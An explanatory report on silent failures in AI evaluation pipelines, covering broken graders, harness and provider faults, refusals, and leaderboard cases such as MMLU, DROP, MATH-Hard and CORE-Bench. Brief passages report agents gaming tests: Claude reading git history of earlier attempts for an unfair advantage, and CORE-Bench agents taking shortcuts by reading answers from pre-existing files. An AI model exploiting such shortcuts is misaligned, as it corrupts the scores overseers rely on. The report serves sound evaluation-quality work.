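# Silent failures in AI evaluation pipelines: how broken graders, harness errors and refusals are found in transcripts, and how to catch them earlier

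## How an evaluation can go wrong without reporting an error

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a set of tasks, applies a rule that decides whether each attempt succeeded, and publishes the share of successes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) observes that these scores shape decisions about which models to release, fund and deploy. Tests of earlier language models mostly asked one question and scored one answer. Many current evaluations test agents, which are language models that work through a job in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Testing an agent takes a lot of software. Some faults in that software stop the program with an error message, and somebody fixes them, but others let the program finish and report a wrong score.

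A silent failure is a fault in the evaluation pipeline that raises no error and leaves a normal-looking score. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an eight-week case study of a single agent system, uses a similar criterion, that the fault was active for some time while the status indicators stayed green. The paper states that its collection contains only failures that were eventually detected. The same is true of all known cases, so nobody can say how common silent failures are.

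### One run from task to average

A run is one attempt by one model at one task. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control loop that turns a language model into an agent. The evaluation harness is the software around the scaffold that starts runs, hosts the environment, keeps the records and calls the grader. The grader decides whether a run passes or fails, and can be a string match, unit tests, a second model acting as judge, or a person. The transcript is the full record of a run, including its instructions, model messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Other names for it are "log", "trace" and "trajectory".

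An evaluation can first go wrong when the task loads. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 open-source harnesses, mentions a dataset that became unavailable when its host changed a configuration, which broke the evaluation immediately. But a task with a missing instruction loads without an error. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical command-line tasks. The agent is told to write a script but not where to save it, and the tests check only one file path, so a correct script saved elsewhere fails.

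Some scaffolds will not install in some benchmark environments. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes infrastructure for large agent evaluations, uses a first phase on 1% of the tasks to find such cases. A scaffold that installs properly can still format the prompt wrongly. Developers train many models on a strict chat template, a format that marks which text comes from the operator, the user and the model. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026), performance can drop considerably if the scaffold passes the operator's instruction as ordinary user text, and the drop looks like weak reasoning.

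Then the harness sends the prompt to the model. An expired access key causes a visible error because the provider rejects the request. But if the prompt is longer than the model can take in, some servers drop the end of the text without reporting an error. The model then answers without having received the question, a fault that El Filali and Bedar list as hidden truncation.

The agent works in an environment, typically a container with its own files and programs. If the container fails to start, there is no run to score. If it starts with files left over from an earlier run, the agent is tested under the wrong conditions. Those files can fill the disk and make several runs fail together. They can also help the agent. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history of previous attempts.

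When the agent finishes, the harness stores the result and passes it on for grading. A failed write to storage normally raises an error, but a run that ends in a way the grading code does not recognise may not. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found such a case on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of agents. One of its benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline, has an agent change flight reservations for a simulated customer. The grading code checks the reservation database only after the agent calls a terminating tool or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. HAL's general-purpose scaffold often sent one closing message and exited before either happened, so the code never checked the database and the harness stored a zero. Only 51% of that scaffold's runs reached the grader, compared with 98% for a scaffold written for the benchmark.

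Graders can also crash, for instance when an outside resource they need is down, but a grader that computes the wrong quantity is worse. The mean_iou function in a library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, should measure how well a predicted image region overlaps the true one by dividing the correctly predicted area by the total area covered by either region. The code left falsely predicted area out of the denominator, so it computed recall, the share of the true region that the prediction covers. A prediction covering the entire image would get a perfect score for that region. Because both measures lie between 0 and 1, the range of the output didn't reveal the mistake. Zhao and colleagues report that a user found it by comparing the output with a reference implementation.

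The scoring code then turns the verdict into a label. If the reference answer is missing or unreadable, the code should raise an error, but some code makes an assumption instead. In LM Eval, a widely used harness, the scoring code for the BBQ test hard-coded the positions of the "unknown" answers and misclassified more than 8,000 answers on a dataset with a different layout.

The last step is averaging the scores, where a setting can determine whether a fault stops the evaluation or passes silently. Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, aborts the whole evaluation at the first error by default. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* shows how to set a tolerance instead, for example 10% of samples. If errors stay below that threshold, the evaluation finishes and prints a score.

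Visible faults become less common later in the pipeline, and silent ones become more common. Zhao and colleagues sorted 16,560 problem reports from the harnesses' public issue trackers. Incompatible environments and broken dependencies made up 36.2% of the reports about installation and setup. Algorithmic errors, where code runs but returns a wrong result, made up 0.9% of those reports and 25.9% of the reports about scoring. Zhao and colleagues call these errors "characteristically silent". A language model did most of the sorting, though it agreed well with human labels on a sample. A larger limitation is that issue trackers contain only problems that somebody noticed, so the real share of silent scoring errors is probably higher.

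### Why the average hides them

Imagine three failed runs of one task. In the first, a command hung until the time limit expired. In the second, the model refused to do the work. In the third, it tried for an hour and got the answer wrong. All three count as zero in the average, but only the third is evidence that the model can't do the task. Even when software initially records these outcomes separately, the distinction tends to be lost later. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a page of Inspect's documentation, explains that Inspect uses one label for a wrong answer and another for an empty output or a refusal. Both count as 0.0, and the default averaging step discards the labels.

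A false fail is a run marked as failed though the work was right or the model was never tested. A false pass is a run marked as passed though the work was wrong or the agent bypassed the task. An invalid run is one whose outcome the test setup decided, so that it carries no information about the model. (Kirgis and colleagues treat such errors as threats to internal validity, which they separate from external validity and from safety.)

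A model can refuse a task openly (a hard refusal) or stop working on it without saying so (a soft refusal). Graders usually count both as failures, as UK AISI found when it reviewed transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. If the scaffold responds to a refusal by prompting the model to continue, the model may keep refusing until it runs out of steps or tokens. Such a run can be called a "refusal cascade", though this is not an established technical term. The refusals don't show in the score, and the length of the run makes it look as if the model was trying to do the task.

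*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of security agents, prevents cascades by stopping a run at the first refusal detected by a simple scanner (a program or model that searches transcripts for a named feature). The scanner looks for a message that makes no tool call and contains an apology or a policy phrase, or for a content-filter signal from the model's provider. It would miss a soft refusal without such a phrase.

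Benchmarks disagree about whether a refusal should count as a failure. *JMed48k* (2026), built from Japanese medical licensing exams, marks refusals, unreadable answers, inference errors and missing outputs as incorrect so that a model can't raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions. That reasoning is good for refusals but weak for inference errors, which a model does not control. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of simulated break-ins, reruns refusals and does not count them as capability failures. There were only 6 refusals in 648 runs at the stages where they occurred, so the choice hardly affected its results. *Beyond Success Rate* counts refused runs as failures on its hacking challenges but reports the refusal rate next to the score, so readers can apply either rule.

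The choice of denominator alone can change a score substantially. Suppose four runs end in a correct answer, a wrong answer, a crash while the agent was working, and a grader reply that the software cannot read. If Inspect is set to continue past errors, it leaves out the last two and reports 1/2. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes an option that scores a crashed run on whatever state it had reached. If that state is wrong, the result becomes 1/3. A harness that counts the other three outcomes as failures would report 1/4. Readers can rarely tell which rule applied. *Rollout Cards* (Masters and Liu, 2026) audited 50 popular repositories for training and evaluation and found none that reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside its headline score. It also found that changing only the reporting rule on stored outputs moved scores by up to 20.9 percentage points.

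### The arithmetic of false fails and false passes

Let *p* be the pass rate on valid runs, and suppose that a share *q* of all runs is invalid and goes down as failed. Only the remaining 1 − *q* can pass, so the observed pass rate is

(1 − *q*)*p*

With 100 runs, *p* = 0.60 and *q* = 0.20, 80 runs are valid and 48 of those pass, so the reported score is 48% instead of 60%. The 12-point gap is under-elicitation, which means measuring less than a model can do because the setup limited it.

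Now let every run be valid, and let the grader wrongly pass a share *f* of the failures. The observed rate is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*

With *p* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.375, the agent fails 40 runs out of 100, the grader passes 15 of those, and the reported score is 75%.

If an evaluation has both faults, the measured success rate is (1 − *q*)(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Suppose 20 of the 100 runs are invalid and count as failures. Of the 80 valid runs, 48 succeed and 32 fail, but the grader passes 12 of the 32 failures. The score is 60%, which matches the true rate even though 32 of the 100 labels are wrong or meaningless. A team that repairs only the grader will see the score fall to 48% and may well conclude that the repair broke something.

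If a model's true pass rate is *p* and a fraction *q* of its runs are invalid and scored as failures, its score falls by *qp*, so strong models lose the most. If a fraction *f* of its failures are wrongly passed, its score rises by (1 − *p*)*f*, so weak models gain the most. A fault that affects two models at the same rate therefore narrows the gap between them but keeps their order. It can reverse their ranking only if it affects them at different rates. On HAL, a fault affected two scaffolds unequally. Across nine models, on the 41 airline tasks that involve the database, the general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower than the specialised one, but the two were level once Liu had graded every run by the benchmark's own rule.

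Dividing an observed score by 1 − *q*, the fraction of runs graded, can give a misleading correction, as the HAL case shows. The published rate was 0.30 with about 51% of runs graded, so the corrected rate would be 0.30 / 0.51, or 0.59. Grading the missing runs gave an overall rate of 0.43. The ungraded runs must therefore have passed at a rate of about 0.27, less than half that of the graded ones. Whether a run reached the grader depended on how it ended, which was evidently related to how well it had gone.

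Even the 0.43 needs some care, because most of the gain came from tasks where the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, and on those tasks the benchmark passes any run that altered nothing. A null agent, which does nothing and should fail every task, would pass that check. On tasks that require a change to the database, the rate rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, but each of the 23 newly passing runs contained the required change, which makes them the clearest false fails in the set. Running a null agent can expose false passes, and running a reference solution, a known correct answer that should pass, can expose false fails.

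Repeating each task changes how visible a fault is. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent would solve a task every time but the setup spoils one run in ten at random, its pass@5 is above 99.9%, while its pass^5 is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. A fault in the task itself, such as a wrong reference answer, spoils every run, so both figures drop to zero.

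### Which scores get investigated

A silent failure triggers no alarm, so somebody has to become suspicious to find it. *Debugging as Evidence-Driven Reasoning* (2026), a study of people who program with data, found that debugging often begins when output differs from what the programmer expected. One participant expected a query to return 207 users and got 200. The gap looked negligible, but it came from a systematic error.

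Expectations affect which errors people find. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (2025) tested this by giving all participants the same coding error and randomly assigning whether it led to an expected or an unexpected result. Participants were significantly more likely to detect the error when the result was unexpected. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) warns, from experience rather than an experiment, that computer scientists who measure their own systems have the same habit. They accept a result that confirms their hypothesis and inspect every step behind one that contradicts it.

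Neither work concerns AI evaluation, but the lesson still applies. A developer will look for a bug when a new model scores below the old one, but is less likely to look when it scores five points higher. LM Eval once gave LLaMA-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, nearly perfect marks on every summarisation task in the LongBench benchmark. A user compared the marks with published results and so exposed a bug in the metric. If the bug had added only three points, it might still be there. HAL's 13-point gap lasted because it fitted the reasonable belief that a general-purpose agent does worse on specialised work. HAL's cost column had a similar defect. It listed one set of fifty airline tasks at $149.98, when the logged model calls came to $74.99, because the code had counted nested calls twice. Liu remarks that both figures are believable.

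Extreme values are easier to catch. According to Anthropic, a 0% pass rate over many runs with a frontier model is most often a sign of a broken task. Zhao and colleagues found that 8.8% of harnesses could raise an alert when performance degrades between evaluations, but such an alert would miss a fault that raises scores. The published cases therefore probably over-represent faults that produced strange or unwelcome numbers. Anthropic's rule is to take no score at face value until someone has read some transcripts. If people followed it, they would check welcome scores too.

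### Faults that make a model look safe

A broken run lowers a model's score in a capability test, but it can make the model look safer in a test for harmful behaviour, because a run in which nothing happened contains no harm. If *u* is the share of valid runs with harmful behaviour, and a share *q* of all runs is invalid and counted as safe, the observed rate of harm is (1 − *q*)*u*. With a true rate of 30%, the observed rate is 24% when a fifth of the runs are broken. When all of them are broken, the observed rate is zero, the same perfect result that an agent that does nothing would get.

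Benchmarks differ in how they score empty or blocked responses. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, counts three empty responses as safe refusals. Three are unlikely to matter, but the same rule would also count three hundred as safe. *UniSAFE* (2026), which tests models that handle several media, counts a request as non-harmful when the system blocks it with an error message or returns nothing. It also reports refusals separately, which shows that most of GPT-5's non-harmful results were refusals. The rule is reasonable when a safety filter has blocked the request, but a failed server may also return nothing, and the two can look identical from outside the system.

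*ManagerBench* (2025) instead treats a missing choice as an evaluation error. It asks a model to choose between two actions, one of which is always safe. One version of Gemini, with a limit on its reasoning, gave no valid choice in 44.51% of cases, and the paper warns readers to interpret that model's results with caution. Counting those cases as safe would have made the measured rate of harmful choices little more than half the rate among valid answers.

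A related fault affects robustness tests, which measure how much a model's score changes when an evaluator alters the prompt. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) calls an alteration that never reaches the model a "silent no-op". The model receives the same prompt both times, so the score difference is exactly zero and the model appears perfectly robust. Tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead in the same way. If a missing tool stops an agent from carrying out a cyberattack, the agent looks harmless.

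People are least likely to recheck results like these. The paper on the coding experiment makes a similar point about placebo tests, where researchers expect to find no effect and are often pleased to find none. A developer who expects a model to behave well is in a similar position when the count of harmful runs is zero. The records may still show signs of a failure, such as a missing transcript or a token count of zero. Harbor's procedure is to rerun or manually audit any such job before including its result in the average.

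## Implausible leaderboard scores traced to scoring code and model access, 2023 to 2025

The Open LLM Leaderboard was Hugging Face's public ranking of openly available language models. The company's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes it as a wrapper around LM Eval, the harness maintained by the non-profit lab EleutherAI, and says it ran on spare capacity in the company's computing cluster. In 2023, two sets of its scores looked wrong enough that Hugging Face investigated and published the causes.

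### MMLU: one test, three scoring methods

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a test of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The leaderboard gave Meta's LLaMA 65B model a score of 0.488, about 15 percentage points below the figure in Meta's paper. In the forum thread *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one participant suggested that Meta's undisclosed prompts explained the gap. Another ran the test with HELM, a harness from Stanford University, and came close to the paper's figure without those prompts, which made the leaderboard's code the more likely cause.

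Hugging Face then ran the same models through LM Eval, HELM and the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU. The prompts differed slightly, for example in whether the word "Choices" preceded the options, but the scoring differed much more. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and each program used those probabilities differently.

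The original code looks only at the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest. A model can earn the point even if it would really have written some other word. HELM takes the token that the model would actually produce and checks whether it is the right letter, so a model that would have written "Zygote" gets nothing. LM Eval, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it. For an answer with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ it computed

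log P(answer) = Σ log P(*t*ᵢ | prompt, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)

Every extra token lowers this sum, so long answers are at a disadvantage unless the code also divides by *n*.

The table shows accuracy for five of the eight models that Hugging Face tested. Random guessing would give 0.25.

| Model | Original code | HELM | LM Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
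| LLaMA 7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

LM Eval put Falcon 40B four points ahead of LLaMA 65B, while the other two programs put it seven or eight points behind. The weakest models scored 7 to 10 points higher under LM Eval than under the original code, so LM Eval was not merely losing correct answers, which would have lowered every score. The weakest models probably gained because a weak model can pick out a plausible full sentence even when it can't connect an answer to its letter, though Hugging Face did not test this.

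So was 0.488 an error? Hugging Face did not declare any of the methods correct. One could choose the method with the highest average, on the grounds that it brings out the most ability. Hugging Face thought that this would favour the original code, although across its eight models HELM's average was slightly higher (0.426 against 0.423). The original code also has drawbacks: limiting the choice to four letters may help weak models too much, and some commercial providers don't expose the probabilities that the method needs. Contributors to LM Eval settled the practical question by changing its method to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. The fault was really in the label: readers took 0.488 for the same quantity that Meta had published. (Some of MMLU's answer keys are also wrong, which no scoring method can fix.)

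The comparison problem persisted. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) tested the major models with the same five example questions per subject and, except for Claude, the same prompts. It compared the results with the developers' own scores and published every raw prompt and prediction, so readers can check whether a model picked the wrong letter or wrote something the scoring code could not use.

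### DROP: correct answers scored near zero

Hugging Face later added DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs) to the leaderboard. DROP requires a model to find facts in a paragraph and then count, sort or calculate with them. One of its scores is F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer that the model produced. Three weeks after the addition, Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* reported that the overwhelming majority of models had F1 scores below 10 out of 100.

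Plotting each model's DROP score against its average on the leaderboard's four older benchmarks gave stronger evidence of a problem than the low scores alone, which could have meant that DROP was hard. Models with higher averages should have done better on DROP too, but only a few models followed that pattern. The rest scored near the bottom on DROP whatever their average.

One cause was normalisation, the step that puts the model's text and the reference answer into a common form before comparing them. In Hugging Face's example, the reference answer is 10, and the model writes "10", two line breaks, and then "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The code splits text at spaces and hyphens but not at line breaks, so "10" and "Passage" stay joined. It then converts every piece that reads as a number into decimal form, which turns the reference into "10.0" but doesn't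 change the joined piece. A later step removes the line breaks and leaves a plain "10", which doesn't match "10.0", so the correct answer earns no credit.

The other cause was the stop token, the character at which the harness ends the model's output, which for DROP was a full stop. Analysts from Zeno, whose software lets people browse model outputs, examined five models and found that none had got any decimal answers right, because the harness cut an answer such as 12.25 off at 12. They also found that good models which wrote long outputs had lower F1 scores. These models had copied the format of the examples in the prompt, so after giving the answer they invented the next passage until they reached a full stop. A correct one-word answer followed by nine stray words has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.1, which gives an F1 of only 0.18.

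Hugging Face tested this explanation by cutting each stored output at its first line break and scoring it again. The new scores correlated well with the other benchmarks, but rescoring could not restore digits that the stop token had cut off. In 10% of cases, the reference was a decimal number and the output had begun correctly before the stop token ended it. Of the remaining outputs, 40% ended in a number that the stop token might have interrupted. Hugging Face concluded that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. A full update of the leaderboard had already taken eight years of GPU time, and Hugging Face removed DROP instead of rerunning them.

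LM Eval followed the official DROP code very strictly, so comparing the two programs would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

### What better answer parsing changed

Removing DROP did not solve the wider problem that a program has to find an answer in free text, read it, and decide whether it equals the reference. On MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult maths problems that the leaderboard used later, a model had to introduce its answer with "Final answer is" and finish with "I hope it is correct." The code then converted the answer with SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, and compared it with the reference.

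Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes failures in extracting, parsing and comparing answers. The scoring code found no answer when a model boxed its result, as is common in mathematical typesetting, or wrote "So it's 1/9". It could not parse intervals, matrices or percentage signs. It also treated 0.333333 as different from 1/3 and "k = 1" as different from 1.

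The clue was again a mismatch with outside numbers, as Qwen models scored far below their developer's figures. Hugging Face replaced the checker with its new library, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models. On average they gained 61 solved problems, or 4.66 points. Qwen scores more than doubled and DeepSeek scores almost tripled, because DeepSeek models usually box their answers. Some models rose 200 places or more, although the overall leaderboard's top four stayed the same.

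The old rule penalised models far too heavily for omitting a phrase. Scores differed by a factor of three between right and wrong parsing, and the leaderboard presented the result as a measure of mathematical ability. The rule had some justification, since following a format is a useful skill and the prompt included five worked examples in the required format.

Math-Verify still produced false fails. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested it and two other rule-based checkers against labels from GPT-4o, which had agreed closely with human labels on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and a larger share of those from stronger models, which solved complex problems whose answers the rules handled badly. Even at a fixed rate, false fails take the most points from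 strong models, so a rate that rises with ability can make progress look slower than it is.

Some of the remaining errors are basic. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so any rejection of a rewrite was an error. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% of the rewrites in its default configuration and 53.8% when restricted to plain expressions. These percentages cover somewhat different sets of formats, because Xin scored each configuration only on formats it claims to handle. In the default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the wrong rejections, often through a trailing full stop or a line break. The same characters caused scoring errors on DROP in 2023. Xin did not measure the effect on any model's score, and real models produce these variants less often than the test did.

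Making a checker more tolerant can create false passes. Another checker in Xin's test allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 but accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards, so 10,001 passed when the reference was 10,000. Huang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added language models as checkers. The models recovered many correct answers that the rules had rejected, but empty characters or garbled text could make those that wrote out their reasoning accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and cites a finding that answer extraction alone can move scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. Unit tests for code tend instead to accept wrong programs.

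### Faults between the evaluator and the model

Even correct scoring code can receive a damaged answer. Evaluators often reach a model through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, concludes in *Why benchmarking is hard* that faults at the provider are the biggest source of evaluation errors.

Epoch AI compared scores under different setups on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Four popular libraries use different prompts for it, and their default temperatures, which control the randomness of the output, range from 0 to 1. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, different prompts and temperatures gave scores between 74% and 80%, a spread no larger than chance would produce on so few questions. Epoch AI then kept everything else constant and changed only the provider serving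 the model, averaging four passes through the questions. The differences were far larger for some models. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives approximate scores from Epoch AI's chart for GLM-4.6, which range from about 80% to below 40% across 15 providers.

The outputs and error messages showed several causes. Some providers returned rate-limit errors, meaning they rejected requests because too many had arrived. Some returned empty or cut-off answers although the model had not reached its token limit. Others had a lower token limit than they advertised, so long answers were cut off. A few requests timed out after ten minutes. Fireworks was among the best providers when Epoch AI called it directly, but through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, it produced both rate-limit errors and damaged answers.

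Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and counted it as wrong if it still failed. It normally resolves such errors before publishing scores, except in extreme cases, so the experiment shows the scores an evaluator would get without checking for them. If GLM-4.6 would have scored 80% with every provider and nothing else was wrong, a score of 40% means that half of the answers didn't arrive intact. Readers can't tell from the chart alone whether a low score comes from lost answers or from a provider running the model badly, for example with an outdated chat template.

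Silent no-ops occur in model access as well as in robustness tests. OpenRouter did not correctly pass the reasoning-effort setting for GPT-OSS to Amazon Bedrock, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Someone reading only the scores could conclude that extra reasoning doesn't help.

A model can score below its ability even when requests reach it intact. The developer MiniMax reports that scores on the agent benchmark tau-bench differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one that most providers imitate. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software, changing the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. No single scaffold is correct, so "error" is too strong a word for these gaps, but they are under-elicitation if someone presents the lower score as the limit of what the model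 can do. Epoch AI also found that providers served newer models noticeably worse than established ones, which is a problem because demand for independent scores is highest just after a release.

Evaluators sometimes cannot run a task. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. For GPT-4.1, it also left out 23 problems that would not run on its infrastructure. It reported a score of 54.6% on the rest, or 52.1% if the missing problems counted as failures. If the model had solved all 23, the score would have been about 56.7%, so the score on the full set would be between 52.1% and about 56.7%.

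Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists the usual reasons for omitting problems, including tests that need network access and conflicting software versions. Epoch AI itself excludes 16 problems and argues that this makes little difference, because at least one earlier run had solved 11 of them. Excluding those problems would change GPT-5 Mini's leaderboard score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Disclosed omissions like these are fairly harmless, since a reader can work out how much they could change the score. If OpenAI had scored the 23 problems it omitted as zero without saying so, it would have published 52.1%, and nobody outside the company could have seen why. Changes to Epoch AI's setup had a larger effect on its own results. In February 2026 it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits together, and the scores of the models it re-evaluated rose significantly.

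### Tools that return part of the data

An agent depends on its tools as much as an evaluator depends on a provider. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. Each call passes from the agent to a wrapper (a small program that translates the request), then through the database's programming interface (API) to the database. They looked for calls that appeared to succeed but returned incomplete, altered or ambiguous information with no warning to the agent.

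A language model compared documentation, public problem reports and web pages to suggest possible faults, and an agent then ran queries to test for them. Two of the researchers checked 198 test cases on 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures. They traced 52 to the API and 25 to the wrapper. The other 14 came from the databases or from the agent's reading of the data, or had no clear origin.

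Most of the outputs were incomplete rather than false. The search tool for EMDB, a databank of electron-microscopy structures, returns at most 1,000 results from more than 61,000 entries. The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbial genomes, drops the fields that describe a genome's quality. For some clinical trials, the wrapper reports success and an empty list of outcomes, while the website shows that nobody has posted results. The agent generally told the user when a service was down but often didn't mention that a result might be truncated.

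Singh and colleagues built the test cases around faults they already suspected, so, as they stress, the 91 in 198 is not a failure rate for tools in general. The division by layer is also uncertain. They list a missing annotation function of the KEGG database as a gap in the wrapper, though they say the API lacks it too. The audit did not measure benchmark scores, but a grader that compares an agent's answer with the full database would fail an agent that had correctly reported everything its tool returned.

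### From odd scores to raw outputs

In the leaderboard and provider cases, inconsistent scores were the sign of a problem. LLaMA and Qwen scored below their published figures, DROP scores disagreed with those on four other benchmarks, and one model's score depended on which provider served it. To find the cause, people had to look at the strings the code compared, the model's output, or the errors the provider returned. ToolUniverse had no scores to compare, so its auditors had to start from the outputs.

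Contributors to at least one large benchmark collection now routinely compare their results with published scores. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the rules for inspect_evals, which holds more than 70 benchmarks. A new implementation must come within 5% of the reference result, and contributors must investigate any larger gap. Gaps are common because benchmark authors often don't publish settings such as the temperature. The rule would have flagged LLaMA's MMLU score at once, but DROP would probably have passed because the official code and the copy shared the same faults.

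The maintainers therefore also read logs by hand to confirm that a frontier model or a person can complete the tasks, partly to catch broken tools that lower scores. Because of cost, contributors often test only a random subset of a benchmark, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data, and Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample can miss rare but important cases. A small sample will reveal a fault like DROP's cut-off decimals, which affects many answers, but will usually miss a fault in one task out of 500.

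## Agent graders that fail correct work and pass wrong work, 2024 to 2026

A grader for a multiple-choice test only has to compare two letters, but a grader for an agent has to judge what the agent produced, such as a changed database, an edited file, a program, or a number from a long computation. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two conditions for a trustworthy result. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark targets. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent solved the task.

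Every grading method depends on assumptions about what correct work looks like. Comparing the final database with a stored copy works only if a single final state is right and an agent can reach it only by doing the job. Unit tests work only if their writer thought of the cases that matter. A numeric comparison depends on a limit for how far a correct answer can be from the reference. If the assumptions are narrower than the task, the grader fails correct work, and if they are looser, it passes wrong work. One benchmark can have both faults, as CORE-Bench did.

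### Correct work marked as failed on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, has 45 tasks. In each one, the agent gets a paper's code, data and README file, and has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the output. In late November 2025, the HAL team published a score of 42% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 running with CORE-Agent, the team's standard scaffold for this benchmark.

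Days later the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that some of the remaining failures were grading errors. The team's account, Sayash Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), reports that switching to Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading by hand raised it to 95%.

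Some of the errors came from a rule that was sensible in principle. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall 95% of the time. For three runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the standard formula is

*m* ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3)

or about five standard deviations either side of the mean. That is generous when results vary. But some programs give exactly the same result every time, so *s* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number. An agent whose answer differed only in a distant decimal place then failed. The rule was strictest for the papers that reproduce best.

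Other questions were ambiguous, and the grader rejected valid readings of them. One task had become impossible because the code downloaded data from an address that no longer worked. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks as correct and removed the impossible one.

Kirgis and colleagues list this case as a 17% underestimation due to overly strict intervals. The 17% is in percentage points, and Kapoor shows that the intervals were only one of three causes. HAL's page *Claude Code* gives the original score as 77.78%, which is 35 of 45 tasks. Removing the impossible task makes that 35 of 44, or 79.5%, so the regrading accounts for about 16 of the nearly 18 points. (The counts don't quite add up. Eight more passes would make 43 of 44, but Kapoor reports two remaining failures, which fits 42 of 44 and a score of 95%. Perhaps one of the eight had already passed.)

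These errors were hard to see while agents were weak, because false fails lower strong models' scores the most. The best agent scored about 20% when the team built the benchmark, and the grader would wrongly fail an agent at that level on only one or two of the eight tasks on average. Kapoor adds that Opus 4.5 often used a correct technique that the designers had not expected. About eight of its ten original failures were not its fault, so a team that treated the last 22% of the benchmark as beyond the model's ability would have badly underestimated it.

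### The same benchmark also passed wrong work

The December review, as Kapoor describes it, covered tasks that the agent had failed, so it could only raise the score. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) later examined passes as well, using Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search transcripts according to written instructions. The model searched failed runs for correct answers, and passed runs for agents that had not reproduced the paper or had computed the wrong quantity. It also checked all runs for whether the agent could have read the answer from a file that existed before any code ran. People then inspected every failed task and every task that the model had flagged.

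This revealed 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts. The errors included wrong reference answers, malformed questions and faulty grading. In one task, the grader treated the text "True" and the logical value true as different answers. Nadgir and colleagues also changed the numeric rule to allow a tiny tolerance at both ends of the interval and to accept an unrounded answer where the reference was rounded. Their corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, keeps 29 of the original tasks and adds 10 new ones. The table shows the effect on Opus 4.5.

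| Version and grading | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard, original grading | 42% | 78% |
| CORE-Bench Hard, corrected by hand | – | 95% |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | 82% | 90% |

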